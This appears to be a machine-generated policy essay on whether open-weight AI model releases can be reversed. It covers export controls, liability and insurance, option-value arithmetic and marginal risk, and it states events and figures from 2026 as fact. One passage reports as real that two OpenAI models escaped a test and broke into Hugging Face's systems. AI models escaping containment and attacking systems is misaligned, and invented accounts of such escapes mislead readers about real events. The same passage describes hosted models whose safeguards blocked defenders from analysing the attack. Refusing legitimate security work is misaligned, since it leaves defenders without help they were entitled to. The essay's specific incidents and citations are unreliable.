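Better rules could improve this. Xu and colleagues found no similar collapse among Python software packages, which list their dependencies in a machine-readable form. When they modelled rules for Hugging Face, they found that making descendants inherit their parents' terms would need almost complete enforcement to make much difference, partly because some models have no parent with clear terms to pass on. Requiring every uploader to declare terms would help even with moderate enforcement. It would mostly help with people who are willing to follow a licence once they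 know about it, since a criminal could ignore the declared terms.

A public site can delist, or remove, a harmful model under its own terms of service, without relying on users' goodwill or on copyright, which was the weak point in Meta's notice. Bengio and colleagues consider delisting a significant barrier to casual malicious users but think motivated ones can still find a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues go further and treat the sites, together with companies that build on or run the models, as the main remaining point of control after a release.

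Export controls work best while only the developer has the weights. Anthropic could obey the US directive of June 2026 in one evening because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were hosted models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls on published weights can work only at certain chokepoints. A government could forbid a company to publish a model, or forbid cloud companies under its jurisdiction to run it. A ban on exporting a file that people in many countries already have would do little. A US export rule of January 2025 did cover the weights of some advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights on the ground that the benefits of publication currently outweighed the risks. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule four months later.

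A US rule about what American companies may publish would leave out many of the models people use. The think tank CEPA, citing research by MIT and Hugging Face, reports that Chinese models account for 17.1% of global downloads and American ones for 15.8%. The US could still regulate American sites and cloud companies that distribute or run foreign models.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that a provider recall a model, and the EU's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider first. Although this is worded as a request, Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that doesn't comply. But a fine doesn't help the provider find copies of the weights or make anyone delete them.

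The Commission could sometimes act against an altered version. Tse and colleagues explain that someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can become a provider under the EU rules. That would help with a company that sells an altered model in Europe, but not with an anonymous uploader or someone who keeps an unaltered copy at home. In practice, the EU can enforce a withdrawal from new distribution much better than a recall.

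*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes controlling the chips that run model weights rather than access to the weights themselves, with safeguards to prevent governments from using those controls for censorship. It compares weights to encryption software, which spreads as soon as somebody posts it, rather than to uranium centrifuges, which a government can inspect or stop at a border. It argues that restricting access to weights would push their use into places that are harder to see.

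This is the only one of these legal tools that might work against old private copies, because every copy needs a computer to run on. It would require agreement between countries and new controls on hardware. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights can't assume that either will exist. The controls would also have to distinguish a dangerous use of a chip from millions of ordinary ones.

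### How much can still be limited

Some people think the usual claims of irreversibility are exaggerated. Their best argument is that a file nobody can run does no harm, and the largest models are very hard to run. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Even if quantisation reduces each parameter to half a byte, the file is 1.4 terabytes, and most of it has to be in fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. A very good consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of that memory, so holding the whole file would take roughly 44 cards. The leaked Mistral model, with 70 billion parameters, would need only about 35 gigabytes at the same compression.

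Far fewer people could misuse a leading model when running it takes expensive hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced actors. A developer could reasonably worry less about a lone teenager with Kimi K3 than about one with a model that runs on a laptop.

Hadley, who generally supports open models, calls the size of Kimi K3 "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property". Somebody with enough money could remove the model's refusals and offer it as an online service from a country that doesn't interfere, so customers would need only an account. Storage is also much cheaper than computing power. An ordinary external hard drive can hold the model's 1.4 terabytes, so people who can't run it today can keep it until hardware gets cheaper or they find a server to rent.

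A second argument is that most people use whatever is convenient. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that users of large open models depend on Hugging Face or on cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that a US ban can reach all of these companies. A banned model would then appeal to ordinary companies about as little as other things sold on the dark web. The article accepts that offshore servers would remain a gap and suggests closing it through international cooperation, particularly with China.

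This argument is persuasive for harms that grow with the number of users. If a model gives bad medical advice, reducing its users from ten million to ten thousand should prevent most of the harm, even though thousands of copies remain. The argument is much less persuasive for an attack that one competent group could carry out with one copy. Such a group is also among the most likely to have saved the file before the ban or to search for it afterwards.

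Most users move from old models to newer ones, and an attacker probably will too, so after a few years the remaining copies of an old model may add very little to what is freely available. This is a good reason to think that the harm caused by any one release declines over time. But the old model itself is no safer. If people could use it to learn how to make a weapon when it was released, they still can, even when newer models give better instructions.

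Image generators provide some evidence that old models can stay in use. Stable Diffusion 1.x dates to a 2021 paper, and much better image models have appeared since. Casper and colleagues still include it among the models that 2025 research highlighted as common tools for making deepfakes, which are fake but realistic images or videos of real people. An old model can be good enough for that purpose, and people already know how to adapt it.

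A model can become less dangerous if its targets change. One that finds flaws in software becomes less useful to an attacker once engineers have fixed those flaws, although many organisations are slow to install the fixes. The human body can't be updated against a disease in a comparable way. Old weights can also become more capable as people invent better ways to use them, so a developer that regrets a release can't assume the danger will fade with time.

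## Harms that money and restored service cannot repair

A model can hurt people outside the company whether or not its developer still controls the weights. Afterwards, companies and courts can do a lot for some victims but nothing for others. A developer should therefore sort realised harm (damage already done to people outside the company) by the best remedy available.

### Four grades of remedy

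The mildest harms are those that someone can repair by giving back what the victim lost. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) deletes a customer's database, an engineer can restore it from the previous night's backup.

Money is a fair substitute for some losses that nobody can undo. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. It is paying out of its own funds, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic can't reverse its copying of the books, but the authors lost mainly income.

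Money is only a partial remedy for a death. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. A court that sides with a bereaved family can award lost income and something for grief, but these cover only a small part of what the family lost. Victims can also be only partly compensated because the company runs out of money. An AI-assisted attack that cut off a region's power for weeks could ruin thousands of businesses. Money would be an adequate remedy for most of them, but the developer might not have enough to pay them all.

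Some harms cannot be compensated. Suppose someone uses a model to design a pathogen that kills most of the people in a country. Many of the dead would have no surviving relatives to make a claim, and there might be no working court to hear one. The developer, its insurers and its bank might no longer exist.

A company can recover completely from harms in the last two grades. Imagine that a hosted model helps someone attack a power grid, and 200 people die. Within two months the developer has blocked the technique, regained its customers, paid $2 billion to the families and raised $3 billion from investors, leaving it with more cash than before the attack. Judged by the company's survival, the recovery plan worked, but it could not bring back the people who died. The same measure would also wrongly count a developer as having failed if it bankrupted itself to pay every victim in full.

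A better plan would track the victims separately from the company, recording how many there are, what the developer has repaired or paid for, and what nobody can repair. The US government's AI task force seems to expect more. In October 2026 it told developers to "remedy any and all harm" from incidents involving their models (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A developer could remedy the deletion of the database, but not the 200 deaths.

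### The judgment-proof problem

The threat of having to pay damages might still make developers careful enough to prevent most of these harms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, Eastland reports. But the threat weakens when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

A person or company is "judgment proof" if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000.

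Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $100 billion it has, so its expected payment is at most $100 million. Other people bear the rest, at least 90% of the expected harm.

This affects how much the company will spend on safety. Suppose that each $100 million it spends halves the chance of the disaster:

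| Spending on safety | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $100 million |
| $100 million | 1 in 2,000 | $500 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | 1 in 4,000 | $250 million | $25 million |
| $300 million | 1 in 8,000 | $125 million | $12.5 million |
| $400 million | 1 in 16,000 | $62.5 million | $6.3 million |

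Spending $300 million is best for society, because the next $100 million would prevent only $62.5 million of expected harm. But a company that cares only about money does best by spending nothing, since the first $100 million would save it just $50 million. In Shavell's notation, society should minimise x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L the loss. A company whose assets y are smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead.

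The company also has too much reason to release the model. If the release brought $500 million in benefits and the company kept them all, the company would gain even though society would lose on average. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage.

How much a company spends on care depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so spending the full $300 million would free it from liability. With the numbers above, a company would need to be worth about $800 billion to spend that much under strict liability, but only about $400 billion under negligence. The $100 billion company would spend nothing under either rule.

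Real executives have other motives. Most don't want to kill anybody, and they may fear prison or disgrace. The calculation shows only how little the threat of a lawsuit adds to those motives when the possible harm is many times what the company could pay.

Some AI developers are now worth much more than $100 billion. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considered a sudden liability of about $20 billion. He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, but that most AI start-ups would go bankrupt and pay victims only in part. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money. Both are now much larger, so a $20 billion liability probably wouldn't bankrupt either of them.

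But the harm in the example is fifty times larger, and a company's market value is a poor measure of what its victims could collect. As Trout points out, much of what the start-ups own is algorithms, reputation and the knowledge of employees who are free to leave. Investors would also value a company less after its model caused a catastrophe.

### What insurance can cover

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance, even though an insurer could pay claims that would bankrupt the company. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion, and $900 million of that would pay for losses the company would not bear if it were uninsured.

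If a government made liability insurance compulsory, the company would have to count the whole expected harm when deciding whether to release the model. According to Shavell, the company will also take good precautions if the insurer can check them and lower the premium in return. If the insurer can't, the company may take even less care than it would without insurance, because its own assets are no longer at stake. Governments could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this could shut out small companies whose activities are worthwhile.

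American car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory AI liability insurance on this model, because insurers who have to pay claims want accurate safety ratings. But insurers of catastrophic AI risk have no past accidents to learn from, unlike car insurers, who have millions.

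Insurance would also cover only a small part of the harm. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover across all its policies, or 2% of the harm in the example. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, so a claim for the full amount of that harm would use up nearly all of it. Ordinary policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies.

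AI Frontiers proposes adding catastrophe bonds. Investors would earn a high return on money they put into a fund, but would lose some or all of that money if a defined AI disaster occurred. The fund might start at $350 million to $500 million and eventually reach a few billion. The bonds could give developers a reason to be safer if their price depended on independent safety assessments, but they would cover only a tiny fraction of the losses from a trillion-dollar disaster.

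### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the current scheme. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge. The total is a little over $16 billion. If that runs out, Congress has to decide whether victims need more.

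The scheme worked well after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and later compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in total, including legal costs. That is less than 0.5% of today's limit, so the case is good evidence that the pool can pay quickly, but not that it could cope with a catastrophe.

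The limit also does little to encourage owners to take care. An owner with one reactor could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and still contribute only about $166 million to the pool, the same as an owner who had done nothing wrong. It would also lose its plant, which is a strong incentive, but that loss would be the same whether the accident hurt ten people outside the plant or ten thousand. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap limits the payment without reducing the risk of harm. The United States relies on licensing and inspection, rather than this scheme, to keep reactors safe.

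A scheme like nuclear insurance would be harder to set up for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that nuclear insurance makes the operator responsible without proof of fault, so victims know whom to claim from. With AI, people would probably dispute what counts as an "AI incident", and it is still unsettled whether the developer or the user pays when a model causes damage.

Several proposals would make AI companies share the cost of a catastrophe. An article in Lawfare suggests making all leading developers jointly liable for damage that one of them can't pay for, which would give them a reason to watch one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes an insurer owned by the developers that would enforce standards and review incidents. Trout works for an AI insurance company and has an interest in the idea, but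 he thinks it would take a government mandate to create such an insurer. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a public backstop for the largest losses, partly because one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once.

Members of Congress disagree about whether to make it easier to sue AI developers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would let people bring federal product liability claims against developers. A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead shield developers from some lawsuits if they publish their models' design specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability* (2025). Making lawsuits easier would increase the chance that a developer has to pay compensation, but it would not increase the funds the developer has available to pay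 it.

Shavell also considers requiring particular safety measures before a company may act. Such a rule applies regardless of the company's assets, but it works only if the regulator knows which measures to require.

### When nobody can learn from the failure

Societies usually make dangerous things safer by trial and error. They see what goes wrong, limit the damage and improve their precautions. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists car accidents, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India among the hazards that people have learned to manage this way.

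In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argues that this approach can't work for existential risks because it needs survivors. These risks threaten to end intelligent life that began on Earth or to permanently and drastically ruin its future. People have to foresee such a danger and get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time". Insurance is useless here too. Bostrom remarks in the earlier paper that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because the winner could never collect.

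Trial and error also corrects bad risk estimates. Carmakers, for example, can find their mistakes in accident statistics. AI developers would not have that correction for an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of such a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the true figure is one in a thousand. The possible mistake alone adds a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate.

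Few AI harms meet Bostrom's definition. A pathogen that killed everyone would, and so would an AI system that escaped control and wiped people out. Bostrom also includes futures in which humanity survives in a permanently ruined condition, so a government that used AI surveillance to make itself permanently impossible to overthrow, worldwide, could qualify. The chatbot suicides and the attack on the power grid do not. Even a pandemic that killed many millions might not, since Bostrom classes the world wars as disasters from which humanity could recover.

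Bostrom also worries that efforts at prevention could do harm. Institutions that act on speculative dangers can make mistakes, and others may use those dangers as an excuse for aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties. A badly designed effort could even increase the total risk.

### Deaths that society accepts

Every death is irreversible, including one in a car crash or from the side effects of a medicine. People accept some of these deaths because cars and medicines are so useful, and they learn from the deaths that occur. When doctors report unexpected reactions to a drug, for example, a regulator may add a warning or take it off the market. Waiting for perfect safety would also kill people. If a regulator held back a good medicine for ten years to rule out every rare side effect, many patients would die of the disease it treats.

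This objection is a good one against any rule that requires a developer to prevent every irreversible harm, regardless of what is lost by doing so. A model that helps doctors diagnose cancer will sometimes contribute to a fatal mistake, but it may save far more people than die from its mistakes. The permanence of a harm is therefore not enough to justify preventing it, and the comparison with cars and medicines suggests three further conditions.

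The most obvious reason some harms cannot be repaired is their scale. A company or country can survive losses that are small compared with its resources, and it can help the victims while it works out what went wrong. Institutions lose the ability to help as the harm approaches the size of their resources.

It also matters whether the harms come one at a time or all at once. Compare a product that kills 1,000 people every year in separate accidents with one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people together. On average, both kill 1,000 people a year. But after a year, engineers have 1,000 accidents to study from the first product and can start to reduce the number. The second product has about a 95% chance of going 50 years without an accident, looking safe throughout. AI systems are prone to the second pattern because thousands of businesses may rely on the same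 model and be exposed to the same faults.

The last condition is that there is no second attempt. Extinction is the extreme case, but publishing a model's weights can create a milder one. If someone uses an open-weight model to start an epidemic, the survivors may learn exactly what went wrong, but the developer can apply that lesson only to its next model, because others can still use the published one to start another epidemic.

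Strict prevention can be justified even when not all three conditions hold. A risk of extinction is enough on its own, even if the process is slow. A sudden attack that killed a million people would also be enough, because although the survivors could learn from it, the lesson would not make up for the deaths. A chatbot that sometimes gives a vulnerable person terrible advice is closer to a medicine with a rare side effect, as long as its developer can still change the model after the first cases.

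## Deciding whether to take a step that cannot be reversed

A developer that waits to publish a model's weights can still publish them later, but once it has published them, it can't make them private again. Economists worked out in the 1970s how much this difference should matter, starting with decisions about wild land.

### The irreversibility effect

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should develop a natural area if it doesn't yet know what the area is worth. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can keep for recreation or open to loggers. If they keep the forest, they can still let the loggers in after learning that few people value it, but if they clear it and then learn that it was precious, they cannot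 undo the loss.

An analyst who compares the average benefits of logging and preservation as if both were final undervalues preservation, because the comparison leaves out the chance to decide again with better information. Claude Henry published the same result in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher define the effect as holding when a decision-maker who expects to learn more makes a first choice at least as flexible as that of one who expects to learn less.

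Irreversibility lowers the value of acting now, but a large enough immediate benefit can still outweigh that loss. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher never denied that immediate development could be right.

### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the model is safe, publishing them brings $1 billion of benefit to society as a whole. There is a 0.5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing them does $100 billion of harm to society and no good.

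The expected benefit of publishing now is 99.5% of 10, or 9.95, and the expected harm is 0.5% of 1,000, or 5. Publishing now is therefore worth 4.95 and never publishing is worth 0, so a developer that considered only these two choices would publish.

The developer could also spend a few months testing the model. Waiting reduces the benefit by 2 units, to 8, because people get the model later. If the test is perfect, the developer publishes a safe model and withholds a dangerous one. The expected benefit of this plan is 99.5% of 8, or 7.96.

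Delay has no benefit by itself. A developer that waited, learned nothing and then published anyway would get 7.96 minus the same expected harm of 5, or 2.96.

| Choice | Value if nobody can recall the weights | Value if a recall caps the harm at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 4.95 | 9.85 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then publish | 2.96 | 7.86 |
| Wait, test, and publish only if safe | 7.96 | 7.96 |
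| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows what would happen if the developer could recall every copy soon after the danger appeared, so that the harm never went above 20 units. The expected harm would fall from 5 to 0.1, and publishing now would become the best choice. The chance that the model is dangerous, the benefits and the test are the same in both columns, so the decision changes only because the release can be reversed. For the same reason, a developer can reasonably launch a hosted model on weaker evidence than it would need to publish weights, provided it would notice the danger and withdraw the model in time.

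The quasi-option value is the value of what a decision-maker can learn by waiting before an irreversible choice. In Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, it is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 7.96 − 2.96 = 5. In symbols, with P for the later value of publishing and H for the later value of holding back, it is

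E[max(P, H)] − max(E[P], E[H]).

In the first term, the developer learns the facts and then picks the better option, while in the second it doesn't know them and picks the option that is better on average. The first term can never be smaller than the second, because the developer can ignore useless information and make the choice it would have made without it.

Other economists use the term for a different quantity. OECD's *Quasi-option value* subtracts the value of the best choice available now from the value of waiting, which gives 7.96 − 4.95 = 3.01. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that the first figure measures the value of learning once someone has decided to preserve, while the second measures the net gain from preserving. Both figures favour waiting in this example.

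A developer should not add either figure to an analysis that already includes the option of testing, since that would count the same gain twice. The OECD chapter treats quasi-option value as a correction for analysts who overlooked the option of waiting. If a developer has compared 4.95 only with 2.96, it should subtract 5 from the value of publishing now, which leaves −0.05 and makes waiting the better choice.

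### When waiting stops paying

Waiting is useful only if the developer learns something and acts on it, but even a mediocre test can justify a delay. If the test misses some dangerous models, the value of waiting falls by 5 units times the share it misses. Waiting is worth 6.96 units if the test misses 20% of dangerous models, and it remains the better choice until the test misses about 60%. If it catches every dangerous model but wrongly blocks some safe ones, waiting is still better until the test blocks about 38% of the safe models.

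Sometimes a decision-maker can learn only by taking the step. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. For example, a company may have to drill off the Californian coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. The case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information. They think this is less common than it sounds, because biologists, for example, can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down.

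Both kinds of learning apply to AI developers. OpenAI discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy only through real use, but it was hosting the model and could still roll it back. Hosting a model first is a bit like drilling an exploratory well, since the developer learns from real use without committing to publish the weights.

Hosting a model can't show everything people would do with its weights. The developer can try some of it privately by training the model further to see how dangerous it becomes, but thousands of outsiders will still think of things it didn't. For dangers that only publication would reveal, quasi-option value gives no reason to wait, although the size of the possible harm may be a good reason not to publish at all. A developer also can't test publication on a small scale, because once one copy of the weights is public, anyone can copy it.

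The effect also has mathematical exceptions. The original proofs cover choices that are all or nothing, or whose benefits rise linearly with the amount of development. Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the conclusions change when the decision-maker chooses how much to develop. Narain and colleagues argue that genuine failures of the effect are still rare, and they accept two. One depends on an oddly shaped benefit function. In the other, the prospect of learning the return on savings can lead a saver who strongly dislikes uneven spending to save less now, even though saving more would leave more options open. Neither case looks much like publishing a model, which is close to all or nothing.

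### What rivals would do anyway

Now suppose the developer in the example has rivals who are about to publish similar models, and that if these models are dangerous, the rivals' releases will cause 80% of the harm whatever this developer does. Its own release then adds only 200 units of harm. Publishing now is worth 9.95 − 1, or 8.95, which is more than the 7.96 from waiting. The calculation leaves out the other 800 units of harm because waiting would not prevent them. Publishing now is the better choice once rivals would cause more than about 60% of the harm.

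Those 200 units are the basis of the developer's marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision. As Tse and colleagues point out, publishing an open-weight model adds very little risk if it only lets people do what they can already do easily elsewhere.

But the total risk can be high even when the marginal risk is low. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes results from OpenAI's tests before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so OpenAI could argue that its release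 added little. The best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate of how human experts would score. People who already had access to those other models had little to gain from gpt-oss-120b, but that does not lower the total risk from all these models together.

The reasoning becomes more misleading when every developer uses it. Suppose two developers have models so similar that either both are dangerous or neither is. If the models are safe, each release adds 10 units of benefit if it happens now, or 8 if it happens after a test. If they are dangerous, one release lets attackers do 800 units of harm, and a second raises the total to 1,000.

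| What the two developers do | Total value to society |
|---|---|
| Both publish now | 14.90 |
| One publishes now, the other waits and tests | 13.91 |
| Both wait and test | 15.92 |

If one developer is certain to publish, the other does best for society by publishing too, since this raises the total from 13.91 to 14.90. If one is certain to wait, the other should also wait. Each can therefore correctly calculate that its own release adds little, yet both still end up with a worse result than if they had both tested. Both would prefer to wait if each could trust the other to do so. This trust is harder to achieve with more developers, partly because the most optimistic one may publish even if all the others wait.

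Risk can also build up over a series of releases. If each new model adds 5% to the existing risk, and its developer compares it only with the models already available, 15 releases will more than double the risk without any single release looking serious. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available, and recommends that they state which comparison they use.

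It is also hard to know how much of the harm rivals would cause. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that a company can't easily judge a competitor's model or be sure its safeguards are weaker. Some risks, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of users, so a careless competitor doesn't cancel out the harm a company causes. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* adds that there are only three to ten leading developers, depending on how one counts, so one developer's share is still a third to a tenth of the total. If the total chance of human extinction were 1%, a tenth of it would still be one in a thousand.

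The argument for using marginal risk is that a careful developer can otherwise fall behind competitors for no benefit. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a fixed standard could put a developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards. That disadvantage is real, and the 8.95 in the example shows that holding back can be the worse choice even for society. A developer should therefore calculate its marginal risk when deciding about its own release, but also report the total risk, because a government or an agreement between developers may be able to reduce the part that no single company controls. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists tracking the risk that accumulates across many developers as an unsolved problem.

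### What withholding can cost

In the example, waiting only delays a benefit. But withholding weights can also do lasting damage, and a developer that ignores this has considered the irreversible effects of only one choice. Sunstein makes the same point about climate policy, writing that policymakers often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Emissions and spending on emission cuts are both hard to undo, and a country that replaces coal with nuclear power takes on other risks that may be permanent.

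Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated July 24, is the most prominent recent case against restricting open weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the letter was a response to the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and it came while officials in Washington were considering action against Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed it. Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell access to closed models, joined a little later.

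Its signatories fear that a few companies will control a technology that everyone needs. Customers of a closed model depend on its owner's prices and decisions, and a fault or break-in at one provider can affect all its customers at once. When Fable 5 was suspended, its customers had to wait, but people with their own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working.

Dominant companies can also entrench their power. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of regulatory capture, in which such companies obtain rules that keep newcomers out. By the time a government decides that it should have encouraged open models, those companies may already have most of the customers and a great deal of political influence. In the worst case, a small group could gain sole control of very powerful AI, and that control could be as permanent as a leak of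 model weights.

Brooks makes a related argument in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the company's best closed model, and Meta became more reluctant to publish its largest models. Brooks argues that if every company holds back its best models, people will always have to rent the most capable AI from a handful of firms, a condition the essay calls "digital feudalism". This is a good reply to the view that a few months' delay is harmless, because even if one delay may be, delaying every release would keep open models permanently behind.

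Withholding can also slow down defenders. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Brookings, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated studying an exploit like launching one. The company then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the team had to examine more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, and that using a local model kept this sensitive evidence inside the company.

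The incident shows that closed models can fail defenders at a bad moment, but not that defenders need every leading model's weights to be public. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted local model ready as a fallback. Commey suggests a provider could also give identified emergency teams special access.

Restricting a model may delay defenders more than attackers. A government agency or a rich criminal group may steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model, while a small hospital's security team may have no substitute. Commey models this with illustrative rates at which each side finds an adequate substitute. At those rates, a sophisticated attacker has about a 61% chance of having one after a year, and a defender about 50%. Publishing the weights would therefore raise the defender's chance of having the capability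 by 50 percentage points and the attacker's by only 39. But publication would also equip opportunists who would never have made the effort to find a substitute. Restricting the model is still better if there are enough of them, or if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

The research lost when a developer withholds a model's weights is the hardest harm to see, because it depends on what outsiders would have done with them. Brooks counted more than 140,000 published derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Many are probably trivial, but if a model is never published, nobody finds out which useful derivatives it would have led to. A discovery delayed by five years also fails to help the people who needed it during that time.

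Brooks accepts that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a danger after its release. Brooks still wants governments to allow publication by default, and to restrict it only when the evidence meets a minimum level of confidence. Safeguards also exist outside the model, since companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests, banks can block payments and software companies can repair flaws.

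The argument's 2025 claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages is now much harder to defend for cyberattacks. Its demand for evidence also works less well for an irreversible step, because the most convincing evidence may be the harm itself. But Brooks would accept a requirement that developers get outside evaluations before release, share the results and record the reasons for their decision. Those evaluations could supply much of the evidence the essay asks for.

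Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a reply to the letter a few days after it appeared. He wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control, but disputed the letter's claim that openness makes AI safer. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to determine whether open weights add risk.

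Both sides have money at stake, so neither side's preference is good evidence of what would be best for society. Axios reports that White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The signatories include companies that sell chips and computing power to people who run open models. Commey notes that a developer can profit from restricting its model by selling subscriptions, or from releasing it openly by making it the standard that everyone builds on.

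The two sides are closer than the public argument suggested. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its best arguments are against a ban on all open weights, which Amodei also opposes. They are weaker against a few months of testing, particularly if closed models have to go through the same tests and so don't gain a longer lead.

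People disagree about whether publishing a model helps attackers or defenders more, and the answer probably differs by subject. Defenders can sometimes repair software within days of finding a flaw, so giving them a strong model quickly may prevent attacks. Developing a new vaccine and giving it to a population takes longer. A developer could reasonably give defenders early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws and then publish it, while refusing to publish one that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

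The worked example can also include a lasting harm from withholding. Suppose waiting carries a 1% chance of making a monopoly permanent. Publishing now would then be better if that monopoly would do society more than about 301 units of harm. Delaying one model by a few months is unlikely to carry even a 1% chance of this, though a policy of never publishing any leading model might carry a much higher one.

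### Which inputs are guesses

Every number in the example is invented, and a real developer would have to guess most of them too. It might estimate the benefit of an earlier release from sales of similar models, and it can measure how often its test catches models it has deliberately made dangerous. But it has no accident record from which to estimate the chance or size of a catastrophe, and it has to guess what its rivals will do.

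A developer can still ask how wrong each guess would have to be to change the decision. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Value in the example | Publishing now becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 0.5% | Below about 0.2% |
| Harm if it is dangerous | 1,000 | Below about 398 |
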